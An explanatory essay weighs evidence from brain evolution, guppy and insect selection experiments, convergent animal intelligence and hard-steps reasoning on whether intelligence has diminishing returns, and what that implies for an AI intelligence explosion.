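# Does Intelligence Have Diminishing Returns? The Evidence from Evolution and What It Implies for Building Smarter Minds

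## What would it mean for intelligence to have diminishing returns?

An investment has diminishing returns when each additional unit still brings a gain, but a smaller one than the unit before. For example, the first sack of fertiliser on a poor field raises the harvest much more than the tenth does. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence also has diminishing returns. Intelligence here means the ability to solve varied problems by learning, reasoning and planning.

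Much of the evidence comes from human ancestry. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes how brain size tripled within about four million years, from the australopiths, our African relatives with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, to modern humans. Then the growth stopped. That is odd if intelligence made humans dominant, because more of it should have made them more dominant. Perhaps further increases in intelligence stopped being useful, in which case people who build smarter machines may reach a similar point. Or perhaps more intelligence would still have helped, but physical limits such as food supply and the width of the birth canal kept brains from growing.

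### Brains, skulls and selection

Biologists call the members of the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line hominins. Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages, against about 405 cm³ for a living chimpanzee:

| Group | Mean (cm³) | Range (cm³) | Skulls |
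|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, an australopith | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis*, early *Homo* | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

*Australopithecus afarensis* lived roughly 3.9 to 3 million years ago, and the oldest known remains of *Homo sapiens* are about 315,000 years old. The rows do not form a single line of descent, because Neanderthals, who died out around 40,000 years ago, were close cousins of modern humans and sometimes interbred with them.

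Brain volume is a useful but rough proxy for intelligence. Species with larger brains tend to have more neurons, but a braincase does not preserve neuron density. Even its volume can be uncertain: researchers measured one skull from Ngawi in Java at 870 cm³ using water displacement and 959 cm³ using a digital scan. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cm³, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The link is also weak among living people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in IQ unexplained. Childhood nutrition or disease may account for part of that.

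Most explanations of the growth start from natural selection, which needs only inherited differences that affect how many offspring an individual leaves. A gene variant that raises fitness, or success in leaving offspring, tends to spread, though chance eliminates most new variants while they are still rare. In the standard approximation for a population of N, a new variant with a fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and if it succeeds it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. Selection favors a variant that makes its bearers cleverer but hungrier only if the cleverness adds more offspring than the hunger subtracts.

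### Three curves

People who argue about "returns on intelligence" often have different relationships in mind. Yudkowsky distinguishes three questions: how much more thinking a bigger brain can do, how many more descendants that thinking leads to, and what selection achieves over time.

**Cognitive return** is the intelligence gained from more brain tissue, more energy or, in a machine, more computing power. Yudkowsky shows how it can diminish with an example about hot dogs. Every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. A bun always takes one unit of effort to make, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on, so nine meals take 45 + 9 = 54 units. If a machine then made the buns with no effort, the cook would save nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so the cook still couldn't make a tenth meal. Similarly, a brain could have one part that scaled badly,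 and improving all the other parts would then free some tissue without adding much intelligence.

**Fitness return** is the survival and reproduction gained from more intelligence. Yudkowsky compares it to lighting. A household whose rooms are already as bright as it wants will use cheaper bulbs to spend less on the same amount of light. Similarly, an animal that already outwits the deer it hunts could become more intelligent and still catch no more deer.

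**Return on selection** is the intelligence gained from a given amount of natural selection for it. Similarly, someone who breeds only from the fastest greyhounds can compare how much speed the dogs gain over the first ten generations with how much they gain over the next ten. Progress might slow because the useful genetic variation in the kennel is running out. It might also slow because an improvement needs several gene variants at once. If variant B helps only dogs that already carry variant A, selection can do little for B until A is common.

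Any one of these curves can flatten while another keeps climbing. Extra muscle may add less and less to a greyhound's speed while the reward for speed stays high, because a dog that wins by a nose takes all the prize money. Similarly, if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, small differences in ability could lead to large differences in number of offspring. Yudkowsky points out that a machine working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better. Conversely, a dog that already catches every hare gains no food from running faster, even though more muscle would still make it faster. A breeder can also run out of useful genetic variation even though more muscle would still add as much speed as before.

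### Why a stop is not a ceiling

The human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. An animal could use that energy for its immune system, its muscles or its young instead. Yudkowsky uses a rule from economics to explain how selection should divide the energy. A sensible investor moves money from investments with lower marginal returns to those with higher ones, until the marginal returns are about equal. Selection should push a species towards a similar balance, in which one more unit of energy adds as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system. The equilibrium brain size is the size at which the fitness gained from one more unit of brain equals the fitness lost.

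A small model makes this concrete. Let b be brain size, let the benefit in fitness be the square root of b, and let each unit of brain cost c. The animal's net gain is then

√b − cb.

At size b, a little more brain adds benefit at the rate 1/(2√b) and adds cost at the rate c. Growth pays as long as 1/(2√b) is larger than c, and the two are equal at

b = 1/(4c²).

With a cost of c = 0.25 per unit, the best size is 4. Going from 3 units to 4 adds 0.268 of benefit, which is more than c, but going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.236. Growth therefore stops at 4, even though the fifth unit would have added 88% as much benefit as the fourth.

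If the cost halves to 0.125, say because the animal has found richer food, the best size becomes 16. That is four times the previous best size, even though the benefit curve hasn't changed. The stopping point is where the added cost of growing further overtakes the added benefit, even if growing further would still bring some benefit.

This is also why it matters to distinguish diminishing, zero and negative returns. At size 4 the returns in the model are diminishing. Zero returns would mean that a fifth unit added nothing, as with the hunter who already outwits every deer, and negative returns would mean that it made the animal worse off even with c = 0. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up gross and net returns. With c = 0.25, every unit beyond the fourth lowers the net gain, and at size 16 a cost of 4 cancels the gross benefit of 4, even though that benefit is twice what it was at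 size 4.

When the cost of a bigger brain falls, the best size rises by an amount that depends on how sharply the benefit curve bends. If benefit grows with the logarithm of brain size, the best size is 1/c, and halving the cost only doubles it, from 4 to 8. If benefit grows as b to the power 0.9, which is nearly a straight line, the same halving multiplies the best size by 1,024. In principle, someone who knew how far the cost had fallen and how much brains had grown in response could work out the shape of the curve, provided nothing else had changed, but skulls show only the growth.

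Even in the simple version, a stop in growth does not prove that benefits were diminishing, because rising costs alone can cause it. If the benefit is b and the cost is cb², for example, growth stops at 1/(2c). The square root also combines the cognitive return with the fitness return. Intelligence might rise in proportion to brain size and fitness with the square root of intelligence, or intelligence might rise with the square root of brain size and fitness in proportion to intelligence. The animal stops at 4 in both cases. Yudkowsky makes the same point about real hominins, whose brain sizes put some limit on what a bigger brain was worth but cannot show how much of that limit came from the cognitive return and how much from the fitness return. The difference matters a lot for building a machine, because a machine would not inherit limits on the fitness return, such as a shortage of deer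 to hunt.

Biologists already explain other animals' brains in roughly these terms. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, an experiment on guppies, suggests that vertebrate brains differ in size because the balance between energy costs and cognitive benefits depends on an animal's way of life. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, start from the view that larger brains generally improve perception, movement and thinking. They then ask why brains grew in some groups of vertebrates and not in others, and look for the answer in costs and constraints.

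### What depends on the answer for AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

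In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the assumption that this argument most depends on. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that sequence is more intelligent than its maker, but their intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

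Diminishing returns do not always lead to a plateau, though. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (a half, a third, then a quarter of the first gain), intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. That is too slow to call an "explosion". The outcome depends on how fast returns diminish, so showing that they do diminish leaves most of the question open.

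The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument assumes a minimum improvement at every step, so a critic has to explain why some machine in the series could not achieve it. That seems logically right, but the argument then depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the key issue and does not claim to have proved. He also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at teaching people to teach, so there ought to be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects one, plausibly because a teacher who is 10% better can't produce pupils who are 10% better still.

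Nothing in the hominin record tests this loop directly. Selection acted on our ancestors' brains from outside, and no ancestor could use its intelligence to redesign its own neurons. Fossils can provide evidence about how hard it was to get more intelligence out of tissue or out of selection. Researchers have to study AI development itself to find out whether intelligence speeds up the making of more intelligence.

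Whether intelligence has diminishing returns can also depend on how it is measured. A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time can complete about 10 steps before its chance of having made a mistake reaches 10%. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, it can complete about 105. Its accuracy has improved by less than one percentage point, but the length of task it can complete at that level of risk has grown about tenfold. Chalmers accepts that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. One way he avoids this problem is to ask about particular abilities instead of intelligence, such as whether better programmers can build still better programmers, and which other abilities would improve along with programming.

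## What does an animal pay for a larger brain, and what does it gain?

The main disadvantage of a larger brain is the energy it needs. Biologists usually express this as a share of basal metabolic rate, the energy that a body uses at rest. Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, put the brain's share at about 8% in mice, over 10% in primates and about 20% in humans. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives 3–4% for most mammals, about 8% for monkeys and apes, and 20–25% for human adults. *The atlas of StW 573*, a study of an *Australopithecus* skeleton from South Africa, gives 9.7% for chimpanzees and 27% for humans, and estimates 6–7.5% for StW 573 itself. The estimates differ, but in all three sources the adult human brain's share is about twice that of other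 primates, or more.

The brain uses a much larger share of the body's resting energy in children than in adults. The share is roughly 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds, according to *The significance of the subplate*. It falls because the rest of the body grows, even though the brain's own consumption keeps rising for years. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain's use of glucose reaches the adult rate at age two, climbs to twice that rate at three or four, and stays there until about nine. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* links this peak to the density of synapses, the connections between neurons. Growth can't explain the peak, because the brain has almost finished growing by age four or five.

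### Where the energy comes from

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a larger brain can evolve only if another organ that uses a lot of energy shrinks. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes the puzzle behind it: a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use about the same energy per kilogram of body at rest. Some other part of the human body must therefore use less, and the human gut is unusually small. But the gut also supplies the body's energy, so the hypothesis must also explain how humans could live with a smaller one, perhaps by changing to richer food such as meat.

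If brains and guts trade off in general, species with large brains for their body size should have relatively small guts. Ana Navarrete and colleagues looked for this pattern in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates, in 2011. Their results cast doubt on the trade-off, according to *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022). Large-brained mammals tend to have a higher basal metabolic rate, which suggests that many of them meet the brain's energy needs by taking in more energy. *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* (Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn, 2016) lists other trade-offs in particular groups: smaller guts in large-brained birds and cichlid fish, smaller testes in large-brained bats, and smaller fat stores in large-brained mammals.

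Herman Pontzer and colleagues argued in 2016 that a higher total energy intake helped to fuel the human brain. According to the expensive-brain hypothesis, a species can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less of it for something else.

*The atlas of StW 573* puts basal metabolism at 1,557 kcal a day for a human and 1,370 for a chimpanzee. At 27% and 9.7% of these totals, the human brain uses about 420 kcal a day and the chimpanzee's about 133, a difference of nearly 290. The human body as a whole uses only 187 kcal more. By this rough estimate, a higher metabolic rate could supply about two-thirds of the brain's extra energy, and the rest of the human body would have to use about 100 kcal a day less than the chimpanzee's. That reduction would have to be larger if the humans in the comparison were heavier than the chimpanzees, because part of the 187 kcal would then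 go to running a bigger body.

Comparisons between species cannot establish cause and effect, because large-brained species differ from small-brained ones in many other ways. Breeding experiments give better evidence. If researchers select animals only for brain size and the gut also shrinks, the two changes are probably connected.

### Breeding guppies for brain size

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. They began with three populations of 75 breeding pairs each, descended from wild guppies in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then dissected the parents, calculated how far each brain was above or below the weight expected for a fish of that length, and added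 the two parents' scores together. In each population, they bred one line from the offspring of the top 20% of pairs and another from the offspring of the bottom 20% (two of the team's later papers say 25%), never mating full siblings. This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

Brain size responded quickly to selection. After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger than the small-brained lines, with no difference in body size. In a sample of third-generation males, the difference was 13.8%. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6% for the fourth generation, and *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports 15.4% for the fifth, along with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. Most of the gap opened within three generations and grew little afterwards, though the samples are too different for a precise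 comparison. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes the quick response as a sign that the relevant gene variants were already present in the population, so selection did not have to wait for new ones.

### What the large-brained fish gained

The team first tested whether the fish could learn to tell two symbols from four. They placed a card with two symbols on one side of a tank and a card with four on the other, and put food beside only one. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which one each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but brain size made no clear difference among males.

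Male guppies may care less about food, so in 2014 Kotrschal and colleagues gave 36 males a maze with a female at the end. Large-brained and small-brained males both got faster over two weeks, but the large-brained males improved more. In the last three days, they took an average of 47 seconds to reach the female, compared with 86 seconds for the small-brained males. Swimming ability probably doesn't explain this gap, because the team had found no difference in it between the two lines, and a guppy swimming steadily along the direct route would need only about 8 seconds.

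*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether larger brains also helped the fish survive. The researchers built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, balanced by sex and brain size. After giving the guppies six weeks to settle in, they added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week.

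Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with about 44% of the small-brained females. On average, the large-brained females survived 13.5% longer. Among males, 38% of the large-brained and 40% of the small-brained survived, which is no real difference. The researchers suggest that large-brained males are also more colourful, so predators spot them more easily, which cancels the advantage of a better brain. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

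The conditions in the streams probably favoured large brains, because the researchers fed the fish nearly as much as they would eat every day. Even a fish whose brain used a lot of energy hardly ever went hungry. The experiment measured how much a larger brain helped against a predator, but it removed much of the usual disadvantage of needing more energy.

### What they lost

The large-brained females had guts 8% smaller, and the large-brained males 20% smaller. The large-brained fish also produced fewer offspring, which directly reduced their fitness.

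Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether large-brained guppies make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better, and found no clear difference in either. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The size gap was clearest at week six, and they had caught up by the age of two. Young males grew at the same rate whatever their brain size. Slower growth can be dangerous for a guppy because its survival and age at maturity depend heavily on its size.

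Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn tested the immune system of 60 guppies by swapping single scales between large-brained and small-brained fish. The recipient's body attacks the foreign scale, and the researchers scored the swelling and discoloration for eight days. The small-brained fish reacted more strongly to the first scale. This first reaction mostly reflects innate immunity, the general defences an animal has without previous exposure. Three weeks later the researchers repeated the swap to test adaptive immunity, which develops after exposure to a specific threat, and brain size made no difference. The experiment did not show whether large-brained guppies catch more diseases.

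The largest measured disadvantage of a larger brain was a shorter life. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept guppies in individual tanks with plenty of food and no predators until they died. Large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, 18% less than the 1,274 days small-brained fish lived. The paper's summary gives the reduction as 22%, but that is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.

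How much these 230 days matter in the wild depends on what kills guppies there. In the artificial streams, a single predator helped to kill about half of the fish in thirteen weeks. A guppy under that kind of threat is very unlikely to reach the age of 1,044 days, so it loses almost nothing by having a body that would wear out early. It gains much more from a brain that helps it escape a predator next week. Where predators are rare, the same brain could do the guppy more harm than good.

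### Objections to the guppy results

In *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that the symbol test showed better learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so had no chance to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food during the experiment, so all of them must have eaten. Healy and Rowe also wondered whether large-brained fish had an inborn preference for one of the cards, but the guppy team had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference.

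They also objected that a large brain may make a fish hungrier, so that it tries harder for a food reward without being any better at learning. This objection is harder to dismiss. The team replied that large-brained females were no keener to feed when tested, but that test used only 24 fish. In the larger feeding test of 2015, large-brained females ate about 47 pellets per meal and small-brained females about 37. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was large and imprecisely measured, so the result is weak evidence that appetites were equal. The maze result therefore matters more, because its reward was a mate rather than food.

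The advantage also does not appear in every test. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a later experiment that gave 96 females a serial reversal task, in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. Brain size did not predict which learning strategies the fish used. Selection changed other traits too. Large-brained guppies explore more and have weaker hormonal responses to stress, and either trait might affect how a fish behaves near a predator.

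A further weakness is the small number of lines. Fish in the same line share ancestors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If one line happens to inherit a weak immune system, dozens of its members will have it. The guppy team included the replicate populations in its statistics, but the experiment still rests on three pairs of lines. In the lifespan study, the small-brained fish lived longer in all three pairs, which is encouraging, but chance alone would make all three pairs differ in the same direction one time in four.

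### Mice, flies and wasps

Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

Goncerzewicz and colleagues have since studied mice that a laboratory in Białystok had bred for high or low basal metabolic rate. The two lines' metabolic rates ended up about 50% apart. The high-metabolism mice had bigger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains were no bigger. They still learned faster, both to find the bottle that held sugar water and to avoid a bitter one. The connections between their neurons also strengthened more after stimulation. Neuroscientists regard this strengthening as one of the main cellular mechanisms of memory.

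In the follow-up, Goncerzewicz and colleagues looked at the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming memories. It was the same size in every line, but in the high-metabolism mice it contained more of an enzyme that indicates how much energy neurons use. These mice seem to have become better learners by using more energy in the same amount of tissue, and measuring only the volume of their braincases would have missed both changes.

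The mouse results also have limits. The high-metabolism and low-metabolism groups consist of only one line each, and many of the differences in the hippocampus were of borderline statistical significance. The researchers note that wrongly counting each mouse as independent evidence would have lowered the p-value for neuron density from 0.05 to below 0.001. Because every mouse ate the same food, the experiment could not test whether a richer diet would have let the gut shrink.

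Researchers can select insects directly for learning, over many more generations. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept fruit flies for 51 generations in conditions that favoured flies that learned associations, and the flies evolved to learn better. But in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) showed that the larvae of these flies had become worse at competing for food. This happened whether or not a fly ever used its ability to learn, so the disadvantage came from having the ability.

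Selecting for other traits can also reduce learning ability. Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, found that flies adapted to poor food learned less well. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well early in life, though the difference disappeared with age.

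Better learning does not always come with a large loss elsewhere. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers selected for fast learning. These wasps lived as long as ordinary ones, stored as much fat and produced as many eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage appeared after selection stopped, when their learning ability gradually fell back towards its old level. Without some disadvantage, there would have been no obvious reason for this decline.

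### Childhood, birth and length of life

A large brain also delays adulthood. Human children grow more slowly than other young primates during the most demanding phase of brain development, and the large-brained guppies also grew more slowly in their first weeks. A child who grows slowly starts to have children later, is more likely to die before having any, and depends on adults for food in the meantime.

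Large brains also make birth risky. A human baby's head is a tight fit in the birth canal, and before modern medicine a difficult labour could kill the mother, the child or both. The traditional explanation is that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient, so human babies are born with much of their brain growth still ahead. Other researchers doubt that a wider pelvis would make walking much harder, and argue that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. A newborn's brain uses a very large share of its energy, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Better nutrition for mothers would have let brains grow further if energy was the limit, but not if the limit was the width of the pelvis.

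Whether a long childhood is worthwhile depends on how long the adult is likely to live, as the economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001 in a passage that Econlib quotes. Hunter-gatherers feed and teach their children for many years before the children produce more than they eat. Robson argued that if our ancestors had died at the rates chimpanzees do, parents could never have recovered what they put in. Mortality therefore had to fall for large brains and long childhoods to be worthwhile.

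A simple calculation with invented death rates shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that people need 20 years to become productive, and that 2% of them die each year at every age. About 67% reach 20, and they live about 50 more years on average, so each birth leads to an average of about 33 productive years. If 6% die each year, only 29% reach 20, and they live about 17 more years on average, so each birth leads to about 5 productive years. Tripling the death rate therefore cuts the productive years per birth to about a seventh. If raising a child uses up what an adult produces in ten years, the average child goes on to produce much more than that at the lower death rate, but less than that at the higher one.

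Intelligence can also lower the death rate, for example by helping people avoid predators or find food in a bad year. In that case, larger brains and longer lives could each have favored the evolution of the other. A small fall in mortality would have made a longer childhood worthwhile, and the cleverer adults it produced would have been more likely to survive. The guppies show the half of this loop in which larger brains improve survival, because large-brained females survived predators better, but their bodies also wore out sooner when there were no predators.

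### Small steps near an equilibrium

When researchers bred animals for larger brains or better learning, they usually found losses in other traits, which establishes that the trade-off is real. In guppies, they measured both the gains and the losses, but these measurements provide little evidence about whether returns diminish.

All of the guppy comparisons are between large-brained and small-brained fish, leaving out the unselected guppies in between. The gap in female survival could mean that large-brained females do better than unselected ones, that small-brained females do worse, or both. To detect diminishing returns, researchers would need to compare at least three brain sizes and check whether the step from small to medium brings a larger benefit than the step from medium to large.

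Even the slope is less informative than it looks. Wild guppies have presumably been near their equilibrium brain size for a long time, and at that size the gains and losses from a slightly larger brain about balance, as in the square-root model. The experimenters could therefore expect to find both gains and losses, whatever the shape of the curve at larger brain sizes.

The brains of human ancestors grew much more than the guppies' did. Tripling a brain takes about ten successive increases of 12%, each about the size of the gap between the guppy lines. Over that much growth, the disadvantages of a larger brain can change, because a species that finds richer food can manage with a smaller gut, and one that escapes its predators has more years to make up for a slow childhood.

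## How often has high intelligence evolved?

Breeding experiments change the size of a guppy's brain by only about a tenth. To study the effects of larger increases, biologists compare animals whose ancestors evolved intelligence separately. Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of the same trait in different lineages, such as wings in birds and bats. Biologists usually take it as a sign that the trait can evolve without extraordinary luck. If crows and octopuses became intelligent independently of apes, greater intelligence must have brought a fair return, at least up to the level those animals reached.

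### Crows, elephants, whales and octopuses

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) collects several such cases. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million.

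The best-known experiment involved a crow called Betty. With no training, she bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. She may have been applying a habit of her species to a new material rather than solving the problem by insight, because Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of her species also bend twigs when they make tools. Crows and parrots do all this with very small brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in bird brains and found them packed much more densely than in most mammals' brains. A macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut, yet its forebrain has more neurons than a macaque monkey's.

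In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But nearly 98% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the cerebral cortex had only about a third as many as a human's. Elephants still use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. According to a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, they are comparable to the non-human great apes.

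Toothed whales have the largest brains of any animal, up to 10 kg in sperm whales. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and some carry coconut shells across the seabed to hide in later.

All these animals learn flexibly and remember well, but none has developed a technology that improves from one generation to the next. Their bodies or lifespans may explain some of these cases. A whale can hold a tool only in its mouth. Most octopuses die within a year or two, which leaves little time to benefit from learning. A crow's brain has to be light enough for it to fly. Elephants are harder to explain, because they can grasp things with their trunks, live for decades and stay in close family groups. Perhaps an animal that eats leaves and has few predators as an adult has little to gain from being cleverer, though nobody has tested that.

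### Levelling off and shrinking

Larger mammals have larger brains, but brain size increases more slowly than body size. Biologists long described this with a power law, under which every tenfold increase in body weight multiplies brain weight by the same factor. With an exponent of 3/4, for example, the factor is 5.6. Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton reported in 2024 that the factor falls as bodies get bigger, so the heaviest mammals have smaller brains than the power law predicts. They found a similar pattern in birds, and suggested that very large brains may take too many resources to maintain.

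This bend shows that brain size levels off relative to body size. It may tell us little about intelligence, because the same bend would appear whether the benefits of a larger brain fell or its drawbacks grew, and a huge body may not need a proportionally huge brain to run it.

Comparing brain size with ability bears more directly on the cognitive return. Mammal brains range from 0.04 g in the Etruscan shrew to 10 kg in the sperm whale. Goncerzewicz and colleagues, who round this 250,000-fold difference down to 100,000-fold, note that cognitive abilities vary much less. One reason is that larger brains tend to have larger neurons, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain weight. Another is that a larger body has more muscle and skin for the brain to deal with. The comparison fits diminishing cognitive returns, but it is imprecise because we have no scale for measuring how many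 times more intelligent a sperm whale is than a shrew.

Brains can also shrink. Venditti's team found that bats' brains became smaller very quickly when bats first evolved, presumably because extra weight makes flying harder. *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal, lived on Majorca, where no mammals hunted it. Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà reported in 2004 that its brain was about half the size expected for its body. Its eyes had shrunk too, so some of the lost brain tissue may have handled vision rather than reasoning.

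The square-root model predicts this kind of loss. If a safer environment halves the benefit of every brain size but leaves the drawbacks unchanged, the best size falls to a quarter of what it was. The lineage then loses brain tissue that still works as well as before but is no longer worth having.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it in machines. Shulman and Bostrom object that this argument ignores the fact that the people observing this outcome are themselves products of that evolution.

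Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might need such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that studies its planet's past will find that intelligence evolved there. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no observers.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were random members of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. In both scenarios, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth favours neither. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses with more observers. If the two scenarios started out equally likely, the easy one would become 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard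 one.

The Self-Indication Assumption settles the question almost without any biological evidence, which is a reason to distrust it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would also make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave that idea any probability above zero. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the answer depends more on the evidence.

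Crows and octopuses are useful evidence under this assumption because humans could have evolved without them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the point with echolocation. Suppose two possibilities start out equally likely, that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers or that it evolves on all of them. People who find bats on their own planet should then consider the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, finding clever animals that are only distantly related to humans makes it less likely that their kind of cleverness is very hard to evolve.

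The inference has two weak points. All these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, which may have evolved them only through extreme luck. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never lead to human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being close to able to do anything else.

### Picking locks against the clock

The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying combinations at random without remembering which ones failed. The first lock takes ten hours on average and the second takes a hundred. The burglar has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening both in time.

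For the lucky burglars, both locks take about equally long. The chance of opening the first lock in any particular minute is about 1/600, and for the second it is about 1/6,000. The chance that the first lock takes 10 minutes and the second takes 40 is therefore about

1/600 × 1/6,000.

The chance that the first lock takes 40 minutes and the second takes 10 is the same product. Every way of dividing the hour is about equally likely, so successful burglars spend about 20 minutes on each lock on average and have about 20 minutes left.

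If the second lock took a million hours on average, only one burglar in 20 million would succeed, but the successful ones would still spend about 20 minutes on each lock. The difficulty of a very hard lock affects how many burglars succeed but has almost no effect on how long the successful ones take.

The lock example is a shorter version of one with five locks in the economist Robin Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). His version also includes easy locks, which take about as long as they normally would, so a lock that needs 36 seconds on average still needs about 36 seconds.

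The physicist Brandon Carter had introduced the underlying idea in 1983. The burglar's hour corresponds to how long a planet can support life, and a "hard step" is an evolutionary change that would normally take longer than that. If intelligence needs n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a time T, then on the planets where all of them happen, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the average time left after the last step is also T/(n + 1). Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, which makes T about 5.6 billion years. With four hard steps, the expected time left would be 5.6/5, or 1.12 billion years, close to the estimated 1.1 billion.

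The steps are evenly spaced only on average. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) stresses that on any one planet they could come at quite different times.

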